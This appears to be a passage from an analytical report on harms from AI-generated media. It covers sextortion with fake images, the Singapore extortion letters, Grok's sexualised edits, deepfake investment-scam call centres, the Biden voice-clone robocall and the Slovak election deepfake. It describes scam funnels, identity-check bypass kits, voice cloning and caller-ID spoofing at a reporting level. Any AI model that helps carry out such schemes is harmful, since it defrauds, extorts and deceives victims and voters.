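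NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have died by suicide after financial sextortion, but it does not report how many cases involved fabricated images. NCMEC (2026) urges young people to get help before deciding whether to pay, because paying rarely stops the blackmail.

### The letters and emails in Singapore

Adults in public life have received similar threats. In March and April 2024, people in Singapore received letters in the post containing a photograph of a man and a woman in an intimate position, with the recipient's face pasted in. The letters threatened consequences unless the recipient wrote to an email address. Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats* (2024) names the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, among the recipients. Police received more than 170 reports, and one 50-year-old victim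 lost $20,000, according to the Singapore Police Force (2024). The police were investigating 12 people suspected of supplying the bank accounts and SIM cards.

A second wave came by email that November. More than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies reported a demand for 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service*, 2024). Five cabinet ministers were among them (Chiu and Lim, *In Singapore, political office-holders, gov't agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail*, 2024). Staff at public hospitals and clinics also received the emails, but none had reported losing money by 28 November (Singapore Ministry of Health, *Statement on Extortionary Emails Sent to Staff of Public Healthcare Institutions*, 2024).

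The ministry called the images deepfakes, but *Over 100 public servants targeted in 'cheapfake' extortion* describes them as identical except for the faces, which seem to have come from public sources such as LinkedIn. Anyone with ordinary photo-editing software could have swapped the faces, so AI may have done little more than save the extortionists some time.

The senders also didn't choose their victims very carefully. They needed only a list of names with public photographs, and they used the same picture for everyone. Economically, this is closer to the fake celebrity giveaways than to the Arup fraud. The emails demanded money, although they looked political because the recipients were prominent.

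### Separating the child-protection counts

Reports to NCMEC that linked generative AI to child sexual exploitation rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025 (NCMEC 2025), and reached 1.5 million for the whole of 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows that most of the reports came from one company checking its own data, so the increase may not reflect a similar rise in offending.

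| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images in AI training data, from Amazon | about 1.1 million |
| Abuse images in AI training data, from other sources | more than 12,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploads and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
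| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | about 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to identify the use | more than 133,000 |

A training-data report means that a company found suspected abuse material in the files used to train an AI model, not that anyone used AI to make the material. Amazon's reports contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a child. The half-year jump probably came largely from the same source. The three kinds of user activity involving abuse images add up to about 182,000 reports, which is a better measure of offending with AI, though it counts reports rather than children. Since 2023 NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse imagery.

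NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports of sextortion in 2025. Reports of financial sextortion rose from over 36,000 in 2024 to more than 50,000 in 2025. NCMEC has not published the share that involved fabricated images. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, because the 2024 REPORT Act requires companies to report online enticement, the category that includes sextortion.

British figures give a rough upper limit on how often sextortion reports from children involve fake images. The Internet Watch Foundation and Childline run Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down or blocked. In 2025 analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 reports, of which 394 involved sextortion. In 221 of the confirmed reports, the child said that at least some of the imagery was fake. The foundation does not say how far these two groups overlap, but even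 if all 221 involved sextortion, suspected fakes would have appeared in at most 56% of the sextortion reports. The true share is probably far lower, since classmates also make and spread such images without demanding anything.

In the first six months of 2026, confirmed reports involving suspected fakes reached 268, more than in all of 2025. By October, sextortion reports had also passed their 2025 total, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

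The foundation also counts AI-generated abuse material that its analysts find online, whether or not anyone has used it for extortion. It identified 8,029 such images and videos in 2025, up 14% from 2024 (Internet Watch Foundation, *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Counting only still images, it found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

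Girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 stills for which analysts recorded age and sex. Boys, mostly aged 14 to 17, accounted for 98% of the sextortion reports to Report Remove in 2025. The two harms fall largely on different children, so a rise in AI-generated abuse images can't be used to measure extortion with fabricated images.

### Grok and sexualised images on demand

On 29 December 2025 the social network X began letting users alter real photographs with Grok, the AI chatbot of its owner, Elon Musk. Users could edit the photographs to undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. The company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav. By then Grok had posted millions of images publicly on X, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations.

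The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million posted over 11 days (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). It judged 12,995 to be sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*) and scaled this up to a higher total of about 3 million, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

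The estimates differ partly because the Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children and covered two more days. Neither estimate measures the number of victims, because one person can appear in many images, and a classifier given only the finished image can't determine whether it shows a real person or whether that person consented. Even if only one in a hundred of the images in the Times's estimate showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok would have posted 18,000 such images in nine days.

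Of these cases, AI's contribution is clearest on X, where a user only had to type a request under someone's photograph and the resulting image appeared publicly. People could paste faces onto naked bodies long before 2025, as the Singapore extortionists may have done, but each picture took some effort and skill.

### Does the fraud model fit?

Distress calls fit the fraud model well, but sextortion with a fabricated image fits only partly. The offender demands money under time pressure, much as the fake executives did, but the victim already knows the image is fake, so a call-back check is useless. Having someone to confide in and a way to keep the image from spreading helps victims more. Report Remove can block an image before the offender posts it, and removal laws such as the US Take It Down Act apply once it is online.

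The Grok images and most of the AI-generated abuse material don't fit the targeted-fraud model, because nobody asks the victim for anything. The people who make them may be seeking sexual gratification or trying to humiliate someone they know. The images don't fit the mass-disinformation model either, because the harm doesn't depend on fooling viewers. Anyone who saw Grok post an altered picture could tell that it was fake, but it still showed the woman undressed to strangers.

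These cases support the view that synthetic media do much of their damage to individuals, but they don't support treating that damage as fraud. Loss figures would count Elijah Heacock's case as $50 and omit the women whose photographs Grok altered.

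## Investment scams that use fake celebrities and politicians

Distress callers and extortionists contact their victims directly, while investment scammers more often advertise to a large audience and wait for interested people to leave a phone number. Many of the advertisements use a deepfake of someone famous to defraud people, and they are shown to a mass audience as political deepfakes are.

Scammers usually start with real footage, such as a speech or a television interview. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that scammers generated new audio with AI and altered the speaker's lips to match. Most of the videos it found showed Elon Musk.

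Some victims lose everything they have saved. In late 2023 Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old retiree, saw a deepfake of Elon Musk endorse an investment and opened an account with $248, according to The Star's *How 'deepfake Elon Musk' became the Internet's biggest scammer* (2024). Over several weeks he put in more than $690,000 and lost all of it. *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) describes an 86-year-old woman who lost more than 900,000 Canadian dollars on a fake cryptocurrency platform, in a scam that used a deepfake of Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney.

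### From the advertisement to the phone call

Beauchamp's first payment was small, as the call centres behind such scams intend. Reporters could follow the whole process after an anonymous source leaked 1.9 terabytes of call-centre files to the Swedish broadcaster SVT. SVT examined the files with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and about 30 other outlets. They published the results in March 2025 as "Scam Empire".

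The files came from two separate operations that ran much the same scam. One, A.K. Group, employed around 85 people in Tbilisi, Georgia. The other employed at least 480 people at offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. Together they persuaded at least 32,000 people to "invest" at least $275 million, according to the *Scam Empire FAQ* by Qurium, a Swedish digital-security organisation that took part in the investigation. Reporters contacted more than 200 of these people, and nearly all said they had lost money to a scam.

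The call centres paid outside marketers, known as affiliates, to find victims. Affiliates placed fake news articles and celebrity endorsements online that linked to a page asking for contact details. Stocks, Mannering and colleagues (2025), in *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*, spoke to a man they call Mark, who hoped to turn an inheritance into a deposit on a house. He said it began when he watched a video of the British television presenter Ben Fogle trading. Mark lost at least £25,000. Fogle's lawyers never found the video, so the evidence for it is Mark's memory, although Fogle published a screenshot of a fake article about himself.

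Everyone sees the same advertisement, but the scam becomes personal once a viewer submits the form with a name and phone number. Someone from the call centre then rings within a day, often within minutes. The British consumer group Which? reports in *We exposed a global AI scam* that its investigators got dozens of calls a day after signing up for a similar scheme, with each caller asking for £200 to £250 to start. DFRLab's *Spanish-language ads amplify scams using audio deepfakes of public figures* (2024) describes the same sequence in advertisements aimed at Spain and Latin America, also with a minimum payment of about $250.

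Qurium's *THE MILKING* describes the first caller at the leaked call centres, a "conversion agent" who asked about age, occupation, salary and investment experience. The answers showed how much the person might be able to pay. The Arup fraudsters had to research their target before making contact, but these agents got the information from the victims themselves. One agent quickly dropped a 21-year-old, presumably because someone so young was unlikely to have much money. People who were kept on had to upload an identity document and a utility bill, as they would at a real broker, and then deposit $250.

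The next day a "retention agent" took over, posing as a personal trading expert. These agents kept notes on the victim's family and hobbies and often stayed in touch for six months or more. They had victims install remote-access software, supposedly to help them use the trading platform, which let the agents see the victims' bank balances. The platform displayed profits, and the agent offered better deals to anyone who put in €10,000 or more. A victim who tried to withdraw money had to pay an invented tax or commission first. Victims got back about 2% of what they had deposited. These rare payouts seemed to be bait for larger deposits, according to an article in Daily Maverick (2025) by amaBhungane, a South African investigative newsroom that took part in the project.

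The affiliates' fees explain why the agents were so persistent. Qurium (2025) found that the larger network paid an affiliate roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit of $250, and $1,350 if the person was Canadian. The call centre therefore lost about $750 on a typical new victim and profited only if the victim kept paying. The advertisement was worth that much because it brought in people willing to talk, and the agents then did most of the persuading over the phone.

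AI played a limited part in these scams. It generated some of the advertisements and some of the photographs in the fake passports that agents showed to victims. In their sales pitch, agents also told people that an "AI-based system" would trade for them. But humans made the calls, and a senior colleague, called the "whisperer", listened in on new retention agents and told them what to say.

These scams existed before deepfakes were common. OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel* describes a similar trade that relied on made-up news stories about celebrities. Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist, sued Facebook over scam advertisements that used his identity and settled in 2019. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he did not see a deepfake scam video of himself until July 2023. One cheap fake in the leak is an article in which the actor Sandra Oh reveals a "secret profit-making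 platform" on a talk show. To measure what deepfakes added, investigators would need to compare how many people signed up after a video and how many after an article, but the published conversion rates combine the two.

### What AI does inside scam centres

AI has since become more useful to the people who talk to victims. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who studies criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated software that gangs use in Southeast Asian scam compounds. The compounds specialise in "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a relationship with someone over time before proposing a fake investment. Thousands of the workers are trafficking victims. Witts (2026) reported on the talk in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*.

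Translation may matter most. The Tbilisi call centre had to recruit speakers of German, English, Spanish and Russian to staff a separate desk for each language. A compound worker who speaks one or two languages can now exchange messages with victims in many others, a change that Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018.

Other tools draft the replies. In an app called Editone, the worker enters a profile of the victim and an invented persona, and the software suggests messages that suit both. It can also clone voices. A separate program tracks how far each victim has progressed through the scam and sets the worker a daily target for contacts, and workers who miss it are punished. Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than run the scam themselves. The tools make each worker more productive and let gangs use people with few language or sales skills. Experiments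 can test whether an AI agent could do the job alone.

Gangs also need accounts to move the money through. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges usually ask new customers for an identity document and a short live video. Huber showed software that generates a fictitious person with a matching passport and video, according to Seals's *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026). The victim never sees this deepfake, which has to fool a bank's software and staff. Better detection had made an older version of the software less successful, so the sellers added new features. In an earlier demonstration, covered in American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026), Huber put the cost of everything needed to defeat a bank's identity check at under $300.

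Seals also cites a March 2026 Interpol finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. This doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference, because the richest and best-organised gangs may have been the first to buy the tools. Huber's demonstrations are better evidence of what the software can do than of how much it has increased losses.

### What Meta earns from scam advertising

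Affiliates often buy advertising from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025, Reuters published figures from the company's internal documents (Horwitz, 2025). In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

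Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

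The $16 billion includes revenue from ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, and the $7 billion covers every kind of scam, with or without AI, so neither figure measures deepfakes. Both are payments from advertisers to Meta, not victims' losses. This revenue gave Meta a financial reason to be cautious about enforcement, and Horwitz found signs that it affected the company's decisions. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. When they were less certain, it charged the suspected advertiser more, which was meant to discourage scammers but also brought in more money from those who stayed. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said this was not a hard limit, and that scam reports had declined and advertising revenue had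 fallen slightly in tests of the higher prices.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that the company could have done more to stop scam ads. Scams and other banned content made up about 19% of its advertising revenue from China in 2024, until a dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

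### Political deepfake or fraud?

In April 2025 Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. According to an internal document, the company's policies "would not flag this account", though Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons. Canada was in an election campaign at the time, and deepfakes of Carney and his rival Pierre Poilievre were promoting get-rich-quick schemes, according to Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game*. Meta had just begun to require advertisers to declare AI-made political content, but the rule relies on them to do so truthfully.

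Such advertisements are common, and many don't sell investments. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* identified 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,600 political advertisements on Meta's platforms and spent $49 million. Some used deepfakes of President Trump or Senator Bernie Sanders to offer fake government cheques, often to people over 65. Meta had approved these advertisers under its special checks for political advertising. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reported in October that fraudsters in India had used fake videos of the prime minister and chief ministers to promote non-existent welfare schemes.

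Researchers count these cases differently because some classify a deepfake by the person it shows and others by its maker's goal. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a database that accepts any deepfake of a prominent political figure. It records the maker's goal and any financial loss separately, so users can pick out the scams. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) has a fraud category for deepfakes made for financial gain and a politics category for any that portray a politician. A deepfake of a prime minister recommending an investment fits both categories.

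Counting these scams as political deepfakes can change the apparent size of the political threat. Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over a year. Scams were the largest group, at 26.8%, while electioneering accounted for 15.8%. Citing all 82 as evidence of election interference therefore means including about 22 attempts to make money. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) also includes financial scams among the misuses of AI in that year's elections.

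There is some reason, however, to count these scams as political. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) describes a deepfake in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, announces a Labour plan to "pull British citizens out of the crisis". Even a viewer who never invested could have come away with a false idea of Labour's policy a few months before an election, although the scam did not depend on this effect.

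### How few viewers have to respond

The same investigation found 321 British advertisements, labelled as political or social, that cost between £15,000 and £31,000 and received up to 1.2 million views. At the highest view count, that is about £12.50 to £26 per thousand views.

The example below follows a million views through the scam. The price of the views and the share of viewers who sign up are assumptions. The other rates come from the Scam Empire files.

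| Step | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Views bought, at $20 per thousand | 1,000,000 for $20,000 |
| Viewers who submit the form (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 |
| People who make a first deposit (7% of those) | 70 |
| Total deposits, at an average of $8,600 each | about $600,000 |
| Affiliate's fee, at $1,000 per depositor | $70,000 |

The affiliate makes $50,000 after paying for the views. The call centre keeps more than $500,000 after the fee and the 2% that victims withdraw, though it still has to pay its staff and the people who move the money. This money comes from 70 depositors, about one for every 14,000 views. The affiliate would break even with 20, or one for every 50,000 views.

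Suppose a political deepfake also gets a million views and persuades 70 viewers to switch from one candidate to the other. The margin moves by 140 votes. Overturning a lead of 10,000 would take just over 5,000 switches, about 71 times as many. A political fake might persuade a larger share of its viewers than a scam does, because changing a vote costs them nothing. But even if one viewer in 1,000 switched, the same share that submits the form in the scam example, the margin would move by only 2,000.

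A scammer can also take money from the same person repeatedly, whereas a propagandist can switch each person's vote only once per election. Beauchamp started with $248 and ended up paying more than $690,000. A scammer can target people in 30 countries and try again next month, while a propagandist has to reach people who can vote in a particular contest before election day.

Publicity is also less of a threat to a scam than to a political fake. Fogle's lawyers could not find the advertisements about him by searching, because the affiliates showed them only to selected users. His own mother had believed the scam's articles. Fogle warned his 639,000 Instagram followers about the scam, but the articles reappeared after his lawyers had them taken down.

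## The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged thousands of Democrats not to vote. Publicity exposed the call within a day, although it rarely stops investment scams. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, later subpoenaed emails, text messages and call records and interviewed the man responsible, so the record is more detailed than for most political deepfakes.

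### From script to phone call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked on campaigns for about 20 years, ordered the call and wrote the script. It accused Republicans of pushing other voters to take part in their primary and added "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite Biden phrase. Then it told Democrats: "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The phrase "save your vote" suggests, though the script never said so outright, that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November, which is false.

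According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning and had two versions of the audio by 10:13. The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a magician living in New Orleans. In NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), Carpenter said he had used ElevenLabs, a commercial text-to-speech service, and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. He was paid $150 through a payment app. The time and cost are Carpenter's own figures, but the email times are consistent with his account, and he repeated the process for NBC with a reporter's voice.

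Carpenter had already made two imitations of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice for Kramer, apparently for automated polls of Republican voters. Carpenter said he believed the campaigns had authorised them. Kramer later told investigators that using an AI imitation of a known politician's voice brought a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls, so he had some reason to expect that people would listen to an imitation of Biden.

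Kramer also falsified, or "spoofed", the caller ID. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people are "more likely to pick up" a local call. He chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The former chair was treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write in Biden, who was not on the ballot, and Kramer found the number in the group's public filings. He gave the number, the audio and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that delivers recorded messages. With his permission, the company added a closing line telling listeners to call the same number if they wanted no more calls.

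Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, the last at 7:12 pm. Officials had first estimated that the calls reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people. The upper estimate matches the roughly 25,000 calls Kramer had originally requested. The audience was at most 9,581, but the FCC's order doesn't give the number of people who answered, though Kramer had also asked for the message to play to answering machines.

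### How investigators found him

The spoofed number belonged to the former party chair, which helped expose the hoax. At about 6:17 pm, two minutes after the calls were due to start, a man who had just received a political call from that number phoned the former chair. Ten more people had called by about eight o'clock. One woman said she had heard from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list. The former chair spent that evening and the next day correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general on Monday morning.

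Even when a caller spoofs their number, phone companies have records of which customer or carrier passed them the call. An industry group that traces illegal robocalls followed these records back to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put many of the calls onto the network. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, and Life named its sister company Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Lingo admitted transmitting 3,978 of the calls, so other carriers presumably handled the rest.

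Kramer had assured Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The public learned Kramer's name on 23 February, when Carpenter told his story to NBC News. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

### A warning about AI?

Kramer says he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI in politics. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying the timing, just before a closely watched primary, gave him "a way to wake up the whole country". At his trial he called it "my one good deed this year".

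Some of the evidence fits this account. Kramer told investigators that he chose the former party chair partly for her media contacts, and that he knew she "would blow it up". If he had wanted the message to pass unnoticed, it would have made little sense to direct complaints to someone so well placed to deny it.

Kramer's conduct afterwards fits less well. When NBC News broke the story, he sent Carpenter a link with the message "Shhhhhhh", and Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Kramer says he had planned to stay quiet only until after the South Carolina primary, but he spoke up after Carpenter exposed him. He had also done almost $260,000 worth of work to get Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, onto ballots in other states. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement in the robocall, NBC found no evidence that it had directed Kramer, and Kramer says he acted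 alone.

His motive may well have been mixed, but he called real voters and told none of them before the polls closed that the message was fake.

### The fine, the acquittal and the civil judgment

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, an offence that doesn't depend on the call's content. It started from $1,000 per call, doubled that because the misconduct was deliberate and egregious, and applied the result to 3,000 calls its staff had verified.

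Kramer was still refusing to pay the fine in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). Under a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, explained in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), an FCC fine doesn't bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case. Until then the unpaid fine gathers no interest.

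The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo and settled for $1 million in August 2024, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Lingo also agreed to verify its customers' identities and to give a caller ID its highest authentication rating only when Lingo had supplied the number itself.

The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate against Kramer in four counties. Eleven of each went to a single trial in Belknap County, where a jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025 (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

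Kramer had admitted organising the calls, so his lawyers disputed whether the laws applied. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that they called the early primary a meaningless straw poll, not covered by the suppression law, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. They also said that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Jurors don't give reasons, so we don't know which argument persuaded them, or whether they believed Kramer's stated motive.

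The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, and three voters had meanwhile sued Kramer and the three companies in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the factual claims against him as true. The court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found that he had broken the Voting Rights Act, federal robocall law and two state election laws. It recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters and a nationwide ban on similar calls by Kramer. Judge McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved this in November. Kramer says he won't pay this money either.

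The League of Women Voters called the judgment a "critical precedent". That seems to overstate its weight, because no one argued the other side at the final stage, and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

### What the February 2024 ruling changed

On 8 February 2024, before the public knew Kramer's name, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Unless an exemption applies, the Act requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC (2024) announced in a press release that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal, but JD Supra, a legal news service, pointed out that the ruling only applies the existing limits to them. A company can still use an AI voice to call people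 who have agreed to it.

The ruling made little difference to Kramer's legal position, because his message was a recording and the Act already covered recordings, whether or not a machine had produced the voice. The ruling matters more for calls in which software generates speech during the conversation. Inside Global Tech (2024) notes that it applies even when a live agent controls the artificial voice, so a caller can't escape the law by having a person operate the clone. The ruling also gave state attorneys general firmer ground for suing.

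The FCC later proposed that callers disclose AI voices at the start of a call. Ramer reported in June 2025 that the agency had shown signs of moving towards looser regulation since Donald Trump's election.

### Did anyone stay at home?

According to Fortune (2024), Kramer denies that the calls reduced turnout and points out that Biden won the primary by a wide margin as a write-in candidate. The result shows that the calls didn't change the winner, but it doesn't rule out an effect on turnout, because Biden could have won easily even if several hundred of his supporters had stayed at home.

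In principle, turnout is easier to study than vote choice, because American election officials record who voted but not for whom. A researcher with Kramer's list could compare the people on it with similar Democrats who were not, but the comparison would be weak. The list's file name suggests it held people who had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary, and such people vote more reliably than most. Their past turnout would also be a poor guide, because in 2024 the president's name was not on the ballot and the party had disowned the contest.

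The likely effect is also small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people heard the message and one in 50 stayed at home because of it. Those 100 lost votes would lower turnout among the people called by about one percentage point, which ordinary differences between the two groups could easily hide. News coverage makes the effect even harder to measure, because by Monday the story had reached voters who never got the call, and it may have prompted some who did to vote after all.

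The three voters who sued all realised that the call was fake, and all voted. They are hardly a typical sample, since someone who stayed at home because of the call might never have learned that it was fake. The people who rang back to leave the list may have thought it was an ordinary campaign call, but their calls don't show whether they voted. Neither the FCC nor the civil court needed to decide whether the call stopped anyone from voting, because the laws they applied also cover attempts.

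### Would an impressionist have done as well?

Kramer could have hired a human mimic instead of using AI. The message was recorded in advance and lasted well under two minutes, so a mimic could have recorded as many takes as necessary, and a telephone line hides many flaws in an imitation.

As with the fake executives, the usual reply is that AI lets more people try. Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, stressed that the deepfake took only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. A convincing Biden impressionist is harder to find, may charge more, and may refuse to tell people not to vote.

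Both points are right, but the reply covers only the voice. AI probably saved Kramer some money and a few days, though he also needed a voter list, a company willing to send thousands of calls at short notice, and enough experience to know which local number voters would take seriously. His profession gave him all three. Someone outside politics with the same software could have made the audio but would have had no obvious way to deliver it, which is a common obstacle for political falsehoods.

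Kramer hired Carpenter to make the recording, which took 20 minutes and which, by Carpenter's account, anyone could learn to do from YouTube. Carpenter then went to the press. Someone repeating the scheme today could make the recording alone and avoid creating a witness.

### Has the tactic spread?

New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, said in February 2024 that he did not want the call to be "the first of many". It is unclear how far others have copied it. A robocall leaves no public post for researchers to find, as a video on social media does, so it comes to light only if recipients notice something wrong and report it. Kramer's call came to light quickly because he gave out the number of someone who was bound to object. A call from a disconnected number that used a local official's cloned voice to announce a change of polling place might go unnoticed for much longer. A lack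 of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had copied it.

Impostors continued to imitate politicians' voices, as in the Crosetto and Rubio cases of 2025, but they contacted a few chosen targets rather than voters.

The legal aftermath is a mixed deterrent to imitators. Kramer faced decades in prison, but a jury acquitted him, and he has refused to pay either the fine or the damages. Phone companies have more reason to be careful. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million over calls it neither wrote nor recorded, and it can't ignore its regulator as easily as Kramer has.

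### A phone scam with a political aim

The robocall had a political aim and is often cited as a warning about mass disinformation, but its method was closer to that of the distress calls, with a trusted number and a familiar voice. Kramer's message asked recipients for one specific thing, which was not to vote in the primary two days later. It relied on their loyalty to Biden and did not try to change their opinion of him.

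The robocall also went through a private channel to a chosen list of fewer than 10,000 numbers. That audience was much larger than the Arup meeting but far smaller than the million views a scam advertisement can buy. The case is good evidence that a fraudster's methods can be used on voters, but it provides little evidence about deepfakes that spread from person to person online.

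## The strongest cases for viral deepfakes: Slovakia, Ireland and fabricated news footage

Unlike the New Hampshire robocall, viral fakes spread because people pass them on, and some have drawn tens of millions of views. Those views are evidence of reach, the number of people who come across a fake. The mass-disinformation model also requires belief (people take the fake for real) and consequence (they act differently because of it, for instance by switching their vote). View counts don't measure belief or consequence, and they measure reach only roughly, since one person can watch twice or scroll past in two seconds.

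### Slovakia, September 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fabricated recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to plot election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The two voices discussed buying Romani votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*. The recording consisted of poor-quality audio with subtitles over a still picture of the pair, but Tódová later said that "it sounded like my voice", according to the press-freedom organisation IPI.

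*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how the Slovak deepfake spread. Someone created the video file shortly after 10 am. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, forwarded it to his followers on the messaging app Telegram, where it drew about 13,000 views. He had taken it from a private account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced further back. At about 3 pm Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts, where it drew roughly 50,000 views. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP put the total at more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 from a single Instagram post.

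The response was quick. Police warned the public about an hour after Marček's posts, Šimečka called the recording "colossal, blatant stupidity", and AFP published its debunking shortly before 10 pm. Facebook then labelled the video false. But Slovakia bars the media from discussing the election in the last two days of a campaign, so news outlets had little freedom to correct the story.

Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Fico had promised to end military support for Ukraine. The final polls had been close, and exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead. Within days The Times of London asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes", and many commentators treated it as a preview of elections elsewhere.

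### Did the recording swing the result?

The order of events doesn't show that it did, as de Nadal and Jančárik argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024). They point out that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and wouldn't answer them, so the exit polls probably understated his vote. A more basic problem is that exit polls are taken after people vote, so they already included any votes changed by the recording, which had appeared two days earlier. The lead that disappeared between the exit polls and the count was therefore a polling error.

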